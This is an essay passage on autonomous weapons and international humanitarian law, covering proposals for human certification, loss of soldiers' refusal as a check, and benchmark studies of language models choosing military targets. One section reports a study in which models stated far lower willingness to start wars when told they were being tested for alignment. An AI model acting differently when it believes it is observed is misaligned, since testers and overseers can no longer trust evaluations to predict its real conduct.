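Heller argues that if people decide badly under fire, they should decide earlier. He calls this "meaningful human certification", a term he takes from the engineer M. L. Cummings. People would first select a lawful target, or a lawful type of target, and then establish that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. After that, nobody would have to approve each attack. The people who program and activate the weapon would still have biases, but they could check each other's work without noise, exhaustion or time pressure.

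The proposal fits a weapon that intercepts missiles quite well, since nobody has time to consider each missile. It fits the warehouse badly, because the displaced family may move in two days after people certify that the weapon recognises warehouses and confirm that this one holds rockets. The approval therefore has to expire after a short time, or somebody has to keep watching the warehouse.

Moving a decision earlier, to calmer conditions, gives people time to check, but they may not use it. A shortage of time does not seem to explain the missing check at Minab.

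Marta Bo, a legal scholar and critic of Heller, objected that nobody has good statistics on how often humans err in targeting, so there is no benchmark to compare machines against. She added that an accuracy rate measured on one sample of data may not hold in a new battle. Two other critics, the military ethicists Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, expected poor data to produce brittle weapons and thought that companies with a commercial interest had exaggerated the weapons' promise.

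Heller stressed in his 2025 reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, that his claim is limited. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it shows that the weapon can comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks machines might meet that standard soon in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in dense cities they may take decades to meet it, or never do so. He also points out that soldiers lack fully realistic training data too, since no exercise can reproduce the fear of death, and that engineers can expose a machine to far more practice situations.

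This version is much easier to accept, though it is far from supporting most uses of autonomous weapons today. The burden of proof may also be harder to meet than Heller suggests. In northern Iraq, reporters found that air strikes had killed civilians far more often than the American-led coalition's own figures implied. If an army fails to count most of the civilians it kills, it can hardly tell which of two methods kills fewer.

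Even if a machine made better decisions than a person, the law might still require a person to decide. *The human nature of international humanitarian law*, a 2018 guest post for the ICRC that does not state ICRC policy, asks whether the law requires the best protection possible or the best "humanly possible". Under the first reading, states should welcome a weapon that spares more civilians, but under the second, a person has to make the judgement even if a machine would make it better. The treaties do not directly resolve this.

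### Who writes the machine's rules?

Dawes (2022) argues in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?* that even a weapon that applied its rules more accurately than any soldier would not remove the main cause of atrocities. Dawes, who has interviewed Japanese war criminals from the Second World War, contends that most perpetrators were ordinary people who killed because armies had trained them, step by step, to see the enemy as inferior. A machine is also "programmed and reprogrammed" by people, so the institution that would have corrupted the soldier can set the weapon's rules.

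Israel raised its civilian casualty limits within hours of the attack on 7 October 2023. With human officers, thousands of people have to apply such a change, and some will do so reluctantly or not at all. With autonomous weapons, it could take effect everywhere as soon as somebody changed a number. A government that wanted to protect civilians could tighten the limits on every weapon just as quickly.

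A machine can also learn prejudice without anyone intending it. Dawes mentions an Amazon hiring program that marked down women because it had learned from a biased record, not because it was malfunctioning. A targeting program trained on strikes in which analysts had treated every man of fighting age as a militant might learn to do the same, and its scores would look neutral.

Errors are another problem, because every copy of a program has the same flaws. If ten out of 1,000 soldiers would mistake a sickle for a rifle, women cutting grass are in danger only if they meet one of those ten. If 1,000 drones run a program that makes this mistake, the women are in danger from every drone, and so is anyone else in the region using a sickle. An average error rate from tests could hide this. Dawes adds that an enemy might cause such failures by feeding the weapons false signals or corrupting their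 training data.

A shared flaw is easier to fix, though. Once engineers find it, they can correct every drone overnight, while an army would have to find and retrain the ten soldiers one by one. This advantage holds only if someone counts the dead, traces the deaths to the program and is willing to ground the fleet until the flaw is fixed.

Lawyers also worry that nobody will answer for what a machine does. *Warfare* sets out the usual objection that a weapon has no guilty mind, so criminal law cannot deter it. Heller replies that the same gap in accountability exists when a soldier kills civilians by honest mistake. He imagines a weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones. The officer who launched it didn't know about the flaw, but the programmer who tested it did, and a court might convict the programmer of assisting in the crime. Courts already rarely convict anyone for a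 bad air strike, so machines may widen the gap only slightly. But when more people are involved, each of them has more people to shift the blame to.

### Losing the people who might refuse

The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that autonomous weapons could make war more common. Voters in democracies dislike seeing their soldiers die, and experiments suggest that they also dislike killing foreign civilians. A weapon that spared both would remove two reasons to stay at peace. Heller answers that the same is true of high-altitude bombing, drones and every other weapon that protects its user, and that a ban would force a country defending itself to risk more of its soldiers. Still, he grants that humane machines might lead to endless war.

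A government that fights with human soldiers also needs them to cooperate. This matters most when leaders turn their forces on their own population. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, and the army went in under other officers and killed hundreds of people at least. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, the special forces who were supposed to storm the Russian parliament did not attack. Their commanders later said they had refused. The coup collapsed within three days of its start.

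The two cases differed partly in how many others refused. A government can replace a single general who refuses, but it cannot easily replace a whole army. With autonomous weapons, it could need only a few programmers, technicians and loyal officers, who would be easier to select, pay and watch, and who would not have to face the crowd.

Soldiers' refusal to obey orders is a weak check. Most of the men in Reserve Police Battalion 101 kept shooting, and governments that expect to fire on crowds often use units chosen for loyalty. But leaders may also decide against giving an order because they doubt their troops would obey it, and nobody can count the massacres this has prevented. Even a machine that followed the law better than soldiers in every ordinary battle could do more harm than good if it removed that doubt.

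### Could a machine refuse an unlawful order?

Grimal and Pollard think a future weapon or robot adviser should be able to reject orders. They propose "robot rules of engagement", under which several independent systems would each make one check. One might continuously re-verify the target while another continuously assesses proportionality. The machine would also check for signs that an order was motivated by revenge or self-preservation, and could reject even a lawful order on that ground. They apply this even to a nuclear launch.

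They compare the idea with the anti-stall system in an aircraft, which lowers the nose when the pilot has pulled it too high. They acknowledge that such systems can also cause harm. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor data caused them to push down the noses of two Boeing 737 Max airliners whose pilots were flying correctly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The same weakness would limit a weapon's refusals. A machine can refuse to attack a building it recognises as a school, but one relying on the records used at Minab would have classified the school there as a naval building. An independent check would help only if it used different information, such as a new photograph.

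An unlawful policy is even harder for a machine to catch. Even a weapon programmed never to attack civilians needs someone to define who is a civilian. President Trump's administration declared that it was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and a machine programmed to accept such declarations would have treated the first strike on each boat as lawful. It might have refused the follow-up strike, because a rule against attacking shipwrecked people is fairly simple to write. Such refusals are therefore a useful safeguard against a cruel or panicking operator, but much less of one against a government that controls the software, unless outsiders can inspect the weapon and the government cannot secretly change it.

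Armies may not want a weapon that can refuse orders. If it refused one lawful order in twenty, it would soon get its users killed, or they would switch the feature off.

### How language models choose targets

Some of this can now be tested, at least for language models, the technology behind chatbots. Armed forces are trying them out for drafting plans and proposing attacks, though the models do not steer missiles.

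Models' results look best on simple questions. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test of eight models with 322 requests for help in breaking IHL, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests, and the best, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused over 98 per cent. But every request was openly unlawful, and real orders seldom are. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of knowledge of military rules, GPT-4o and other models of its generation mostly scored above 93 per cent, but did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners.

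Models that know the rules do not always follow them when they are trying to win a war. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Five of the actions were attacks on plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five were attacks on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as a port.

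| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one attack on a civilian target | About 67% | About 33% | About 17% |
| Attacks on civilian targets per simulation | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Attacks on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Expected deaths per attack on either kind, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected deaths per attack on either kind, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

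All three models sometimes chose clearly unlawful attacks, and the expected harm rose as the crisis went on. The estimates of deaths are rough, since Drinkall based the figure for each kind of target on three past attacks. The menu may also have encouraged violence, because half of its options were military strikes.

On the other hand, each simulation involved 252 actions, with six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns. Choosing at random would have produced about 42 attacks on civilian targets, so even Llama 3.1 mostly avoided them. No human officers played the same game, and Drinkall acknowledges the lack of a human baseline, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would do better or worse than the person it replaced.

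These models are also old now, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 in 2025. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer set on 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with dilemmas such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a lawful course 92 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 per cent, but a small Llama model did so only 31 per cent of the time. A drone with no reliable connection may have to carry a small model. Accuracy also fell when Li and colleagues compressed the models to fit weaker hardware or withheld information, though asking a model to reason step by step reduced violations.

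An error rate of 8 per cent would be alarming in an army that carried out 1,000 strikes in a day. But this figure isn't a rate of war crimes, because the scenarios were deliberately difficult and two legal experts decided what counted as lawful. Experts disagree so widely about proportionality that some officers would presumably fail the same test.

Certifying such a system is also hard because language models can judge war differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model judged 32 situations ten times, then judged them all again with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added. Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every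 model. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the added sentence, while civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 with it.

The question was about starting a war rather than picking targets, and a real test would not be so obviously a test. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were being deceptive. People behave better under observation too, which is one reason to distrust soldiers' survey answers. But certification relies on the weapon behaving in battle as it did in the test, so testers would at least need to check whether it acts differently when nothing indicates that it is being tested.

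### Dividing the decision between people and machines

Bo also objected that the choice between human and machine is somewhat artificial, because most armies plan to combine them. Heller agrees that this deserves study, but concludes that people should be kept in the loop only if the weapon can't be trusted. This rule overlooks arrangements in which the human and the machine catch each other's mistakes.

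The most promising option is a machine that can block an attack but cannot start one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff propose 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and the commander catches half of the wrong ones. That leaves 50 wrong strikes. A program that caught 60 per cent of those would cut them to 20. But if 40 of the 50 came from old records that the program also used, it would miss those 40 and catch only six of the other ten, leaving 44 wrong strikes. Giving the program its own source of information could therefore matter more than making it more capable.

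Such a program would also block some lawful attacks. If it wrongly blocked attacks on 5 per cent of the 900 correct targets, commanders would lose 45 targets and would want a way to overrule it. An army could require a second officer to give a written reason for overruling it, although that could become as much of a formality as any other approval. Staff might also grow careless if they expected the program to catch their mistakes. Still, a program that can only block attacks would not add strikes of its own or replace the soldiers who might refuse to take part, and an attack by a frightened or vengeful operator would have to pass its check.

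In other cases, it makes sense for a human to decide earlier. After checking that no airliners are due, a ship's captain can authorise a gun to fire at fast incoming missiles within a certain distance for the next hour. The captain has made a real decision, although nobody approves each shot. Giving the same permission over a city for a month would leave almost everything to the machine, because nobody could know in advance who would be there.

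Arkin suggested that machines could also record misconduct, which many soldiers surveyed in Iraq were unwilling to report when a comrade was responsible. But someone outside the unit has to see the recording, and the Pentagon did not readily give Congress the unedited video of the follow-up strike in the Caribbean.
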